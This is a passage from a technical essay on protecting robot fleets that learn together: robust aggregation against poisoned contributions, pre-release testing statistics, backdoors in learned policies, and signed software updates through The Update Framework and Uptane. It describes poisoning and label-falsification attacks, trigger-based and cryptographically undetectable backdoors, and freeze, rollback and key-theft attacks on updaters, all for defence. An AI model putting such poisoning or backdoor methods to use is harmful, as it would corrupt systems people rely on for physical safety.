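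A robot operator can record trusted data in its own test laboratory without using customers' footage. But the laboratory will not contain every customer's shelves and packaging, so FLTrust may give little weight to the sites whose data would improve the model most. *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) turns each contribution towards the trusted direction instead of scoring it. This keeps part of an unusual change, but the further a contribution points from the trusted direction, the more the server alters it.

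A server can use trusted robots instead of trusted data. *EnCAgg*, by Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), assumes that the server knows at least two honest contributors, which could be the operator's own test robots. The server reduces all the changes to the two directions in which they vary most and looks for dense clusters there. It uses the distance between the known honest contributors to set how close together changes must be to form a cluster. It then generates artificial points around the edge of the honest cluster, which can link the cluster to honest outliers that would otherwise look like noise.

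This way of searching has an advantage against small changes to many weights. If several bad robots make the same tiny shift in every weight, the shifts add up along one direction, where they may stand out even though ordinary distances look normal. The advantage shrinks when honest sites differ for good reasons, because those differences may dominate the two directions the server examines. Zhang and colleagues also designed the method for attackers who behave honestly in some rounds to gain trust. Defences that always split contributors into two clusters handle such attackers badly, because they discard honest robots in rounds without an attack.

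FLDetector checks whether each contributor's updates are consistent over time. The server predicts a contributor's next update from its earlier ones and from how the shared model has changed, and flags a contributor that keeps departing from the prediction. An honest robot might also depart from it after an operator moves the robot from packing boxes to assembling stools.

The loss, which measures a model's error on its training data, can give similar clues. In *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (Bhaskar, Minimol and Binu, 2026), each contributor reports its loss, and the server reduces the weight of any whose loss jumps or stops changing. The reduction lasts for several rounds, so one good round does not restore an attacker's influence. Accuracy was 84% with this defence, against 41% for plain averaging. The evidence is weak because the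 test had five contributors, one of them malicious, and 20 rounds of training on handwritten digits. The attacker misreported its loss, which plain averaging doesn't use, so it is unclear why accuracy fell so far without the defence. An attacker could also evade detection by reporting a believable loss.

The compression method of Shome and Eiers does not rely on what contributors report, because the server takes all the measurements itself. They argue that an attack strong enough to do much harm will usually disturb these measurements. That is plausible for a single round, but the method may miss a small bias repeated over hundreds of rounds. They tested it only on contributors with similar data, whereas a fleet at many sites would have very different data.

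### What encryption hides

Almost all of these defences need access to each robot's contribution. Secure aggregation deliberately hides individual contributions, because someone who holds a single model change may be able to work out private details of the data behind it. Krum, the median, FLTrust, FoolsGold and the clustering methods therefore cannot be used in their normal form. In the seven-robot example, the server would receive only the total. If that total were −34.85, the server could detect that something was wrong but not which robots were responsible. If the bad robots sent 0.8, the total would be 6.75, which looks ordinary.

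Some methods check robots' changes without showing the server each one. Bhaskar and colleagues describe work that borrows from group testing, in which a laboratory pools blood samples to save tests. The server sees totals for overlapping groups of contributors, and a robot that belongs to several suspicious groups becomes a suspect. Other researchers compute similarity scores on encrypted changes, which takes more computation. An operator that owns all its robots may not need this encryption. The choice is harder when the robots work in hospitals or homes and the customers do not want the operator to see their individual changes.

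### How strong real attackers are

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argue in *Back to the Drawing Board* that this literature exaggerates the danger. They point out that many attacks assume that the attacker controls up to 25% of contributors. For Google's phone keyboard, with about a billion installations, that would mean 250 million phones. They argue that realistic shares are far smaller, and that even simple defences are enough against them.

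Plain averaging lost at most 2 points of accuracy in three tests when 0.1% of contributors trained on poisoned data, but it lost between 3.7 and 10 points when only 0.01% sent deliberately harmful model changes. With a robust rule, the loss was below one point in most settings even when 1% of contributors were bad. Limiting the size of each change worked about as well as the more sophisticated rules, and it did not reduce accuracy on CIFAR-10 when all contributors were honest. Under the same conditions, the robust rule Krum reached 46.9% accuracy, compared with 86.6% for plain averaging.

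Chen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion five years later. They gave the attacker control of 1% to 10% of 100 contributors and had the server choose ten at random in each round. Attacks became unstable and depended heavily on the dataset, and several that had looked strong either stopped working or obviously damaged ordinary performance. This was largely because of the random selection. They calculated that an attacker who wanted four bad contributors in nearly every round would have to control 71 of the 100. They also found that 11 of 14 federated learning platforms listed no defence against poisoning, and most of the 14 relied on simple averaging.

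Mouri and colleagues argue that plain averaging is not enough, but their main results assume that 20% of contributors are bad, the kind of share Shejwalkar and colleagues consider unrealistic. The studies therefore conflict less than they seem to. Both found that a basic robust rule is much better than none, and they differ mainly over how many devices an attacker can realistically control.

Robot fleets fit the pessimists' assumptions better than phones do. One bad robot out of 96 is more than 1%. A fleet may also use every robot in every round, which removes the protection of random selection. Robots with the same software share the same flaws, so taking over many may take little more effort than taking over one, as the flaw in Shark's cloud service suggests. But an operator that owns its robots and maintains their software has far more control than a phone app's developer, and Shejwalkar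 and colleagues consider attacks unlikely among small groups of professionally run organisations bound by contracts.

If an attacker can only falsify labels, and the robot otherwise follows the training procedure, its updates cannot be arbitrarily bad. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024) proves that, against such attacks, the plain average is as good as any rule can be, apart from a constant factor, when contributors' data differ enough. Robust rules can do worse because they discard legitimate differences between honest robots. The seven-robot example shows the same effect when the bad robots send 0.8.

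Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks*, extended this result to machines that exchange models directly with their neighbours. In one test, ten machines each held images of a single digit, and one machine's labels were false. A weighted average performed well in both network layouts, while five robust rules performed much worse than it in one of them. A robust rule has to work in the worst neighbourhood, where bad machines may be common even if they are rare across the network.

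This finding matters because wrong success labels are among the most likely faults in a robot fleet. An operator that can verify each robot's training software might reasonably average the updates after limiting the size of each one. If an intruder could alter the software, a trimmed mean after nearest-neighbour mixing would be safer.

### When the policy learns by reinforcement

In reinforcement learning, the policy tries actions and training strengthens those that earn a reward, so the policy produces its own future training data. If a bad update makes every robot avoid the left-hand shelf, no honest robot will collect the experience that would correct the mistake. Updates from honest robots also vary more, because a few lucky or unlucky attempts can alter what a robot learns, and this gives an attacker a wider range in which to hide.

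Fang, Wang and Gong (2025), in *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning*, showed that existing robust rules for this setting can fail. Their attack is designed to turn the combined update as far as possible from its honest direction, rather than to maximise its distance from the honest value as earlier attacks did. As a defence, they divide the contributors into groups and train a separate policy for each. Every policy then proposes an action, and the robot takes the majority choice, or the geometric median when the actions are continuous.

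If 96 robots form 12 groups of eight, five bad robots can corrupt at most five policies, which leaves at least seven sound ones. But each policy learns from only eight robots, and in the phone-packaging experiment described earlier, a policy trained on eight robots' experience did worse than the one it started from. The fleet would also have to run 12 large models for every movement, and the median of their proposals could fall between two good paths around an obstacle.

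*Robust Federated Q-Learning with Almost No Communication* (2026) takes a simpler approach for Q-learning, which estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring in each situation. It adapts median-of-means, so the server averages the robots' contributions within groups and takes the median of those averages. The robots also communicate very rarely, which gives an attacker few chances to repeat a bias. It is an open question whether such a method could train a VLA model, which has gigabytes of weights and produces continuous movements.

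## Testing a new policy before release

Screening and robust aggregation both let some harmful contributions through, and honest training can also make a policy worse, so the operator must test each new version before the fleet uses it. The tests usually run from cheapest to most expensive: replaying recorded situations, simulation, running the new version alongside the current one without letting it control the robot, and trials on real robots. Each test can serve as a gate, with a pass mark that the operator sets in advance. A version that misses the mark goes no further.

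### Replay of recorded situations

In a replay test, engineers run the new policy on images and instructions from old recordings and compare the movements it proposes with the recorded ones. No robot moves, so the test is fast and safe. It can expose a corrupted weights file, swapped camera feeds or a policy that has become too slow. It also shows where the old and new versions disagree most, so people can review those moments first.

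But a recording does not change with the new policy's actions. If the policy commands a reach two centimetres too far left, the next recorded image still shows the gripper where the old policy put it, so the error never grows into a dropped lid. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds that replay can penalise a good action merely because it differs from the recorded one.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, checked how well replay scores predict driving in a simulator, where a car's mistakes affect what happens next. They used rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Across seven driving systems, the distance between the proposed path and the human driver's path had a correlation of −0.36 with the driving score. A perfect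 error measure would have given −1. With only seven systems, −0.36 could easily be due to chance.

A replay score that checks for collisions, leaving the road and lack of progress did much better, with a correlation of 0.90 with simulator results across eight systems. But the system with the third-best replay score came fifth in the simulator, apparently because it lost points for driving too slowly.

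Recordings also cover only the situations that earlier drivers or policies got into. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) compared recorded traffic with the behaviour of a driving policy in a simulator. Some combinations of situation and action were common for the policy but rare in the recordings, so a replay test would rarely have tested them.

### Simulation

In a simulator, each action the policy takes affects the situation it faces next, and engineers can run thousands of attempts, including ones that would be dangerous on real robots. How well the results match those on real robots varies widely between studies.

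*RoboWorld* (2026) reports one of the best results. Its simulator is a network that generates the video a robot would see after each movement, and its scores for eight policies had a correlation of 0.989 with a real-world leaderboard. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) found much weaker agreement. It compared five VLA policies in three conventional simulators and on a real arm, with 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real attempts. The average rank correlations with reality were 0.40, 0.575 and 0.70. (The real rankings were themselves uncertain, with only five real attempts for each policy, task and type of disturbance.)

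The simulators also differed in which weaknesses they exposed. On the real arm, unfamiliar objects hurt performance most, but one simulator made changes in the objects' positions look worst. Developers who relied on it could have spent their time on the wrong problem. Briefly fine-tuning the policies on data from the best simulator raised its correlation from 0.70 to 0.875, but a release test that does this evaluates a slightly different policy from the one the robots will receive.

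Tasks that depend on precise contact are especially hard to simulate. In *X2Real* (2026), the correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.96 for general tasks but 0.74 once three precision tasks were included. One policy put glasses on a wooden shelf in 70% of real attempts but never in simulation.

Passing a bad version in simulation is more dangerous than rejecting a good one. In *SIMPACT* (2025), simulation and reality agreed in 89% of cases overall, but 15% of cases in a pivoting task and 20% in a dough-shaping task succeeded in simulation and failed on the robot.

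Learned video simulators can underestimate or overestimate how often a policy succeeds. In *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a simulator based on the video generator Veo underestimated success, while both simulators tested in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made tasks look too easy. Realistic video is a poor guide to which simulator to trust. In *GigaWorld-1*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined more than 324,000 simulated segments and found that realism mattered less than whether the video kept following the robot's actions over a long attempt.

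Most of these correlations come from policies that differ widely. Two successive releases of one policy may differ by only two percentage points, and a simulator that can distinguish a good policy from a poor one may not detect a difference that small.

An operator can correct a simulator's bias by running some of the same situations on a real robot. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, call their method SureSim. In its simpler form, it estimates real performance as

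$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} s_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - s_i),$$

where the first term is the average score in $N$ simulated trials and the second is the average gap between real scores $y_i$ and simulated scores $s_i$ in $n$ matched pairs. Suppose the policy scores 0.90 in 700 simulated trials. In 60 matched pairs, it scores 0.88 in simulation and 0.80 in reality. The corrected estimate is 0.90 − 0.08 = 0.82.

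The method also gives a confidence interval, and the number of real trials it saves depends on how well the pairs agree. SureSim saved about a quarter of the real trials when the correlation was 0.72, about a fifth when it was 0.59, and none in a third experiment where it was −0.05. Most of the real testing was therefore still needed even with a fairly good simulator.

### Silent running beside the current version

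In silent running, or shadow mode, the new version receives live sensor data and proposes actions while the current version keeps control. Tesla described this kind of testing to California's vehicle regulator in a letter about its 2017 work (Evans, 2018, *Tesla letter reveals how customer-owned cars test AV tech in shadow mode*). A fleet whose policy runs on central servers could do the same by sending each image to both versions, though this would take more computing.

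Testing on live data exposes a new policy to real timing, current conditions and any rare events the fleet meets. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested upgraded robot capabilities first in isolation and then silently alongside the existing ones. A fault that made a capability retry erratically never appeared in the isolated tests but reliably appeared in the silent ones.

The weakness is that nobody sees what the new version's actions would have caused. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, suggests estimating the difference in risk with a separate model:

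$$\Delta = \hat{C}(s, a_{\text{new}}) - \hat{C}(s, a_{\text{current}}).$$

Here $\hat{C}$ predicts the cost of taking action $a$ in situation $s$, so a positive $\Delta$ means the new version looks riskier. The result is only as accurate as the cost model. The test also never shows whether the new version could recover from its own mistakes, because the robot always carries out the current version's action.

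Silent running is therefore best at finding faults that are visible in a single decision. Waymo cars stopped for a school bus and then drove on, for example, and silent running could have shown staff that wrong decision without any car acting on it.

### Trials on robots kept out of training

Only a trial on a real robot tests the policy, the hardware and the physical task together. The trial should use robots that contributed no training data, because a policy can overfit to the robots it learned from. Even robots of the same model differ in calibration and in how precisely they move.

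In an early training stage of the 96-robot study, *Learning from Fleet Experience*, the policy's success on the harder tasks could fall below the starting level when it learned from human corrections on a single robot. The researchers suspect that the policy had adapted to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits. Larger hardware changes can be worse. *Robot-to-Robot Transfer of Public VLA Checkpoints* (2026) warns that a laboratory can download a published policy, run its developers' own code on a task the policy was trained for, and still see it fail almost every time. A different arm, gripper or camera position is one possible reason.

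The 96-robot study used only two test robots. If one robot in 20 has a camera mounting that the new policy handles badly, two robots chosen at random will both be unaffected 90% of the time, and running more trials on those two will not reveal the problem. The operator would need to test 59 robots for a 95% chance of including an affected one. If only a few are available, it makes sense to choose robots that differ as much as possible in age, repair history and workplace.

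### What a number of trials can support

Suppose a version completes $n$ trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is $p$, the probability of such a clean run is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this probability drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Three hundred trials without a failure support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 1%. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that appears once in 10,000 encounters, testers need about 30,000 encounters.

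| Trials | Upper bound on failure rate if all are clean | Chance of seeing a 1-in-10,000 fault |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 0.2% |
| 120 | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 26% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 95% |

Two test robots that each finish an attempt every four minutes would need 1,000 hours to make 30,000 attempts. The whole 96-robot fleet makes that many in about three working days, so silent running is a good way to look for rare faults. For road vehicles, *Literature Review on Maneuver-Based Scenario Description for Automated Driving Simulations* (2024) cites an estimate that an automated highway system would have to drive 6.6 billion kilometres to show statistically that it is at least as safe as a human driver. Waymo's fleet, which was covering two million miles a week in late 2025, would take about 39 years to drive that far.

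When there are some failures, the Wilson interval gives a reasonable range for the true success rate. For an observed rate $\hat{p}$ in $n$ trials, with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, it is

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}.$$

The phone-packaging policy trained on 96 robots succeeded in 118 of 120 trials, or 98.3%. The Wilson interval for that rate runs from about 94.1% to 99.5%. (The simpler textbook formula, $\hat{p} \pm z\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})/n}$, would give an upper limit of 100.6%, which is impossible.) Over the 9,834 attempts of the fleet's working day, the Wilson interval corresponds to 45 to 580 failures.

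These figures assume that the trials are independent and resemble the robots' real work. If staff run 30 trials on each of ten table layouts, they have 300 trials but have tested only ten layouts. Even if no trial fails, the results give little information about how the policy will perform on other layouts.

### Comparing two versions and stopping early

Trials on real robots are slow, so testers want to stop as soon as the answer is clear. An ordinary statistical test isn't designed for this. It has a 5% false-alarm rate if the testers choose the number of trials in advance and check the result once. If they check ten times at even intervals and stop at the first significant difference, the rate rises to about 19%, because each check is another chance for a false alarm.

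*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test called STEP that lets the tester check the results after every pair of trials. The tester sets a maximum number of trials and a total false-alarm rate. Before testing starts, a computer works out which combinations of successes justify stopping, and spreads the allowed false-alarm risk evenly over the possible stopping points.

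In one experiment, two versions of a policy from the same training run folded a towel on a real robot. The earlier version succeeded in 56% of 50 trials and the later one in 92%. STEP would have settled the comparison after 19 trials of each. Smaller differences take many more trials to settle. Two other policies put a carrot on a plate in 68% and 76% of attempts, and the comparison was still undecided after 100 trials of each.

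A newer method, N-SCORE, also uses partial credit, such as half a point for grasping an object and then dropping it. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, describe it as a running evidence score that starts at $X_0 = 1$ and changes after each pair of trials:

$$X_n = X_{n-1}\,[1 + \xi\,(r_{\text{new},n} - r_{\text{old},n})].$$

The two $r$ values are the versions' scores, each between 0 and 1, and $\xi$ sets how much each result counts. Testing stops in favour of the new version when $X$ reaches $1/\alpha$, which is 20 for a false-alarm rate of 5%.

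With $\xi$ fixed at 0.5, a trial multiplies the evidence by 1.5 if only the new version completes it, halves the evidence if only the old version does, and leaves it unchanged if they tie. Eight wins without a loss bring the evidence to 25.6, which is enough to stop. With one loss, the new version needs ten wins. N-SCORE itself adjusts $\xi$ using the results so far.

Early stopping is safe because, if the new version is no better, $X$ has no tendency to grow and its expected value never rises above 1. Since $X$ also starts at 1 and cannot go negative, its chance of ever reaching 20 is then at most one in 20. On existing evaluation data, including more than 4,500 real robot trials, N-SCORE needed up to 70% fewer trials than tests that fix the number in advance.

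Before a release, the operator often cares more about ruling out a regression than about proving an improvement. An undecided test must not count as a pass, because even a difference of eight points can remain undecided after 100 trials, as in the carrot example. A better release criterion is evidence that the new version is at most, say, five percentage points worse. The evidence rule can test for this if the tester adds 0.05 to each difference in scores. With $\xi = 0.5$, each tie then multiplies the evidence by 1.025, so a new version that matches the old one every time passes after 122 pairs.

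Developers may also have several candidates to compare. Five versions make ten pairs, so dividing a 5% error rate equally allows only 0.5% for each comparison. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) eases this restriction by passing the unused error allowance from settled comparisons to open ones. Simulation results can guide which versions to test first. If the simulator is wrong, the comparison may need more real trials, but the limit on false conclusions still holds.

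### Rare situations that get worse

Even a correct comparison of averages can approve a harmful version. Suppose a test has 980 ordinary packing tasks and 20 tasks with glass vials:

| Version | Ordinary tasks completed | Vial tasks completed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 931 of 980 (95%) | 18 of 20 (90%) | 94.9% |
| New | 951 of 980 (97%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 96.1% |

The average improves even though the new version drops half the vials. This is easier to notice when both versions run the same tasks. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) sorts pairs of attempts into four groups: successes kept, successes gained, successes lost, and failures in both. It uses these groups to measure how a policy copes with a sudden change during a task, but they work equally well for comparing releases. In the example, the net gain of 12 successes might consist of 38 gained and 26 lost, with eight of the losses among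 the 20 vial tasks.

A regression suite is a collection of situations that every new version has to handle. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes Waymo's suite, which puts each candidate release through simulated conflicts with other road users, some carried over from earlier releases and some new, and measures collisions and the risk of serious injury. An operator can add every real incident to such a suite, so that no later version reintroduces the same fault unnoticed.

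The suite also needs separate limits for each kind of situation. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) proposes two steps. In the first, a version that breaks any absolute rule fails immediately. The second assesses how likely and how severe the remaining failures are in versions that passed the first. A warehouse operator might make striking a person an absolute failure but allow a small rate of dropped boxes.

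Setting a separate limit for each situation produces more false alarms. With 100 situations and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, a good version will fail about five of them by chance. Engineers can repeat the failed situations with fresh trials, as long as they decide beforehand what result will clear the version. Each situation also needs enough trials, because even twenty attempts with vials without a failure would still be compatible with a failure rate of nearly 14%.

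A test suite becomes less useful if developers tune the policy to it. *LaWanle* (2026) avoids one family of driving benchmarks partly because their few scripted scenes let policies overfit to the simulator. Operators can reduce this problem by varying the lighting and object positions, and by keeping some test situations secret from the training team.

A test suite can't cover situations that nobody thought to include. In June 2025, Waymo (2025) announced that it had published the twelve acceptance criteria it uses to judge whether its system is ready for the road. Two months later, it released the software that drove past stopped school buses.

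### Why a clean result says little about a backdoor

The bounds above apply only to situations like those in the test. More trials improve the chance of finding an ordinary fault, but not of finding a backdoor whose trigger never appears in them. After 300 clean trials, the failure rate in ordinary work is probably below 1%, but the rate with the trigger present could still be 100%.

Guessing the trigger is rarely practical. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10^{16}$ four-word sequences, and testing them all at a million per second would take more than 300 years. The trigger searches described earlier help only with some kinds of backdoor.

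*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that even better testing cannot always find a backdoor. The trigger is a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. A tester who can only give the model inputs and observe its outputs cannot find the backdoor without breaking the signature scheme. For one class of learning algorithm, even someone with the weights and the training data cannot detect the backdoor. These proofs concern classifiers, and a real attacker would probably plant something cruder in a robot policy. But an operator cannot count on that, so they have to control who can supply the training data, the base model and the training code, and who can alter the finished policy.

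## Signing and delivering the update

After a policy passes its tests, someone could replace the file before it reaches the robots. Digital signatures guard against this. The operator computes a hash of the file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one bit, and signs it with a secret key. Each robot holds a matching public key, which can check signatures but cannot make them. The robot can then download the file over any network and detect tampering. An updater that installs whatever its server lists, like the one in the DoFun head units, lacks this protection.

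### Why one key is not enough

The simplest arrangement keeps a single signing key on the server that publishes the updates, so that new versions go out automatically. Anyone who breaks into that server can then sign a policy of their own, and every robot in the fleet will accept it. The intruder doesn't have to copy the key if the server will sign files on request. *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010) treats being able to get files signed as equivalent to having the key.

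Intruders broke into two distributors of the Linux operating system in 2008. At Fedora, an intruder got into the server that staff used to sign software. A passphrase protected the signing key, but staff typed it on that same server, where the intruder could have recorded it. Fedora then sent users a new key in a package signed with the old one, but anyone who had stolen the old key could have sent a fake replacement the same way. At Red Hat, special hardware kept the intruder from copying the key, but the intruder still signed several malicious versions of OpenSSH, a program for remote logins. Red Hat then had no secure way to make its customers' computers reject them.

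### Four roles with separate keys

The Update Framework, which Samuel and colleagues began in 2009, divides the signing among four roles. They sign small metadata files that describe the updates, and each role has its own keys:

- Root signs the list of public keys that belong to each role. If a thief steals a key, root signs a new list without it.
- Targets signs the name, size and hash of every file that machines may install. It can delegate part of this job, for example by letting a gripper supplier sign gripper software and nothing else.
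- Snapshot signs a list of the current version numbers of all the targets files, so that a machine gets a set that belongs together.
- Timestamp regularly signs a short statement containing the hash of the latest snapshot file, which tells a machine whether anything is new.

The timestamp key has to be online because an automated process uses it, but a thief gains little from it alone. The root keys should stay on devices with no network connection. The framework also forbids online keys for any role that machines ultimately trust to determine which files they may install.

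A role can also require several signatures. If each of five keys independently has a 1% chance of being stolen in a year, the chance that a thief gets the three keys needed to sign for a three-of-five role is about one in 100,000, compared with one in 100 for a role with a single key. The operator can also lose two keys and still sign. Keeping all five keys in the same office safe would undo most of this benefit.

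### A second repository for vehicles

In *Uptane*, Kuppusamy, Brown and colleagues adapted the framework for cars. A car contains many small computers called electronic control units (ECUs), which come from different suppliers and vary widely in computing power. The manufacturer wants to choose the software for each car, because cars of the same model can have different parts or paid features. A server has to make that choice whenever a car checks for updates, so it needs online keys.

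Uptane handles this with two repositories, each with all four roles. The image repository holds the approved software, and people sign its metadata with offline keys. The automated director repository looks up each car in a private inventory and uses online keys to sign a list of what each ECU should install. A car that performs all the checks installs a file only if both repositories describe it identically. An intruder who controls the director can therefore choose only among files that people have already approved. A robot operator could use the same arrangement to give a new policy to a few robots first.

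### One update, step by step

Suppose a manufacturer has new weights for the computer that drives a car. Under version 2.1.0 of the Uptane standard, the update goes through these steps:

1. Each ECU signs a report of the software it has installed, the latest time it knows, and a number that changes with every report. The primary ECU, which downloads updates for the others, signs the whole collection and sends it to the director.
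2. The director compares the reports with its inventory and works out which new files are compatible. It then signs instructions that link each ECU's serial number to a file name, size and hash.
3. The primary obtains the time from a secure source. It then updates the director's root metadata one version at a time. Each new version needs enough signatures from both the old keys and the new ones.
4. The primary checks the director's timestamp, snapshot and targets files in that order. Each needs enough valid signatures, must not have expired, and must not be older than the copy the car already has. The timestamp file gives the hash of the correct snapshot file, which in turn gives the version number of the correct targets file.
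5. If the director has listed something new, the primary makes the same checks on the image repository's metadata. It follows any delegation to the supplier who signed the file.
6. The primary compares the two descriptions. The size and hashes must match, along with the hardware type and the release counter, a number that rises with each release, if the manufacturer uses them. The counter must not have gone down since the last update.
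7. The primary downloads the weights, stopping at the stated size so that an endless stream cannot fill its storage, and checks the hash.
8. The driving computer receives the metadata and the weights from the primary, checks them again, and confirms that the file suits its hardware. It installs the file when conditions are safe, such as when the car is parked, and reports the result.

An ECU with room for only one file has to overwrite its working software before it can check the replacement, so an attacker who sends it invalid data can leave it with nothing to run. Kuppusamy and colleagues recommend enough extra storage to keep the old version until the new one passes the check.

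### The attacks these checks stop

In an arbitrary software attack, the attacker supplies a file they made themselves. The signatures and the comparison between the repositories stop this unless the attacker has stolen the right keys.

A replay or rollback attack uses a genuine but outdated file. Suppose someone kept a copy of Tesla's faulty beta 10.3 and its signature, and later sent both to a car. The signature would still be valid, so a car that checked nothing else would install the file. Version numbers and release counters prevent this, but they also make it harder for an operator to restore an earlier version after a bad release.

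In a freeze attack, the attacker keeps sending the metadata that the car already has. Every signature is valid and nothing is older than before, so the software treats the car as up to date. Expiry dates limit how long the attack can go undetected. If the timestamp file expires after a day, the car can detect the problem within a day. It still may not get the update, because anyone who controls the network can block it.

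Genuine files can also do harm in the wrong combination, such as a new policy with old camera software that scales the images differently. Snapshot metadata prevents an outsider from mixing files from different releases. An attacker inside the car's own network could still show different releases to different ECUs, so in Kuppusamy and colleagues' design the primary broadcasts the same metadata to all of them at once. The manufacturer can then tell from the signed reports in step 1 whether only some ECUs installed the update, which can also happen when a car loses power.

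An attacker can use the rollback check to block genuine updates. The Update Framework's *Security* describes a fast-forward attack, in which the attacker raises a version number so far that every later genuine update looks old. Under Uptane, a car recovers by deleting its stored timestamp and snapshot files when the root role replaces the keys for those roles.

Expiry dates work only if the car has the correct time, and ECUs often lack a reliable clock. In the original design, each ECU sent a random number to a time server, which signed the number together with the current time. An attacker could not reuse an old reply because it would contain the wrong number. Version 2.0.0 dropped this server and let manufacturers choose their own secure time source, according to NYU Secure Systems Lab's *Uptane V.2.0.0* (2022).

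### Full and partial verification

A primary must perform full verification, which covers the metadata from both repositories. The standard recommends full verification for the other ECUs too, but allows partial verification for those that cannot do it. At a minimum, a partially verifying ECU checks the time and the director's targets file, then confirms that the software matches that file. It relies on the primary to compare the two repositories. An ECU that cannot do even partial verification must not receive updates over the air.

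Partial verification saves memory and computing time, but it lets someone who steals the director's online keys do much more damage. Kuppusamy and colleagues recommend full verification for every safety-critical ECU. A computer that can run a large robot policy has ample power for full verification, so partial verification makes sense only for small parts such as motor controllers.

The table below draws on their analysis and on a later paper, *A Comprehensive, Automated Security Analysis of the Uptane Automotive Over-the-Air Update Framework* (Lorch, Larraz and colleagues, 2024). It assumes that the attacker can also intercept and send messages outside and inside the vehicle.

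| Stolen keys | Gain against an ECU with full verification | Gain against an ECU with partial verification |
|---|---|---|
| None | Can block updates, or freeze the ECU if it continues without a fresh time | The same, and can leave ECUs with incompatible versions |
| The primary ECU's own key | Can send false reports of what the car has installed | The same |
| Image repository keys only | No bad installation unless the director selects the attacker's file | The same |
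| Director keys | Can combine approved files that do not work together | Can install any software, including old versions |
| Director keys, plus the image repository's timestamp and snapshot keys | Can also mix versions of the targets files, and freeze the ECU until the earliest expiry date | Little more, since the director keys were enough |
| All of these, plus one supplier's key | Can install any software on ECUs whose files that supplier signs | Little more |
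| All of these, plus the image repository's main targets keys | Can install any software on any ECU | Little more |
| Root keys of both repositories | Can replace every other key and extend expiry dates indefinitely | Can make the takeover last |

If a thief obtains enough root keys, The Update Framework advises the operator to assume that the affected machines carry malware. The operator then has to replace the root keys outside the update system, which for a robot fleet could mean visiting every machine.

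### Weaknesses that formal analyses found

Lorch and colleagues used mathematical models to search Uptane for sequences of messages that violate its security guarantees. They tested eight security properties against nine kinds of attacker, mainly for ECUs with partial verification, and got an answer for 69 of the 72 combinations. They rediscovered five known weaknesses and found six new ones, and the body that maintains the standard acknowledged the findings. None of the attacks requires the image repository's offline keys.

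In the most worrying attack, the attacker freezes an ECU without stealing any key. The attacker blocks the messages that carry the current time and replays old metadata, which never appears to expire because the ECU's clock doesn't advance. Kuppusamy and colleagues had concluded that a freeze attack would require the director, timestamp and snapshot keys. Whether the attacker needs those keys depends on what an ECU does when it receives no valid time. Lorch and colleagues found that the primary should continue according to one part of Uptane's deployment advice, while all ECUs should stop according to another.

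Version 2.1.0, the latest on Uptane's list of releases, still lets an ECU use the most recent time it could verify. A robot operator can close this gap by limiting how old that time may be. A robot whose last verified time is older than the limit should refuse new versions and alert staff. It is harder to decide whether the robot should also stop working, because an attacker who could block time messages could then halt the fleet.

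If the manufacturer changes metadata without raising its version number and leaves out the release counters, an attacker can also force a rollback without stolen keys by replaying an older file. Lorch and colleagues suggest that a manufacturer might do this to switch freely between two versions it considers equivalent. A robot operator could make the same mistake with two policies that have similar success rates.

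They also found two ways to replay a car's old installation reports, which could lead the director to choose the wrong update. Version 2.1 of the standard fixed both.

Other analyses reached similar conclusions. In *Towards a Formal Verification of Secure Vehicle Software Updates*, Hagen, Lundqvist and colleagues (2025) report that Boureanu (2024) found several flaws in Uptane 2.0 in *Formally Verifying the Security and Privacy of an Adopted Standard for Software-Update*. They also summarise *A formal framework for security testing of automotive over-the-air update systems*, in which Kirk, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) turned attacks from a formal model into tests on real hardware. Uptane's defences held in those tests, but attacks such as freezing became possible when an implementation left out the expiry checks.

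Lorch and colleagues found no complete, freely available implementation of Uptane. The version in Automotive Grade Linux, a widely used software platform for cars, lacked part of the metadata verification. A buyer told that a robot "uses Uptane" should therefore ask which checks each of its computers performs.

Hagen and colleagues studied a rival design called UniSUF, using an automated tool to verify properties such as authenticity and protection against replay. Their proof assumes that the vehicle leaves the factory with a trustworthy root certificate, so it doesn't cover cases where someone tampers with the certificate before then.

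### Signing model weights

Both frameworks can deliver model weights, although neither was designed for them. The Update Framework treats file contents as opaque and allows any extra information in the signed metadata, but the operator has to decide what to include.

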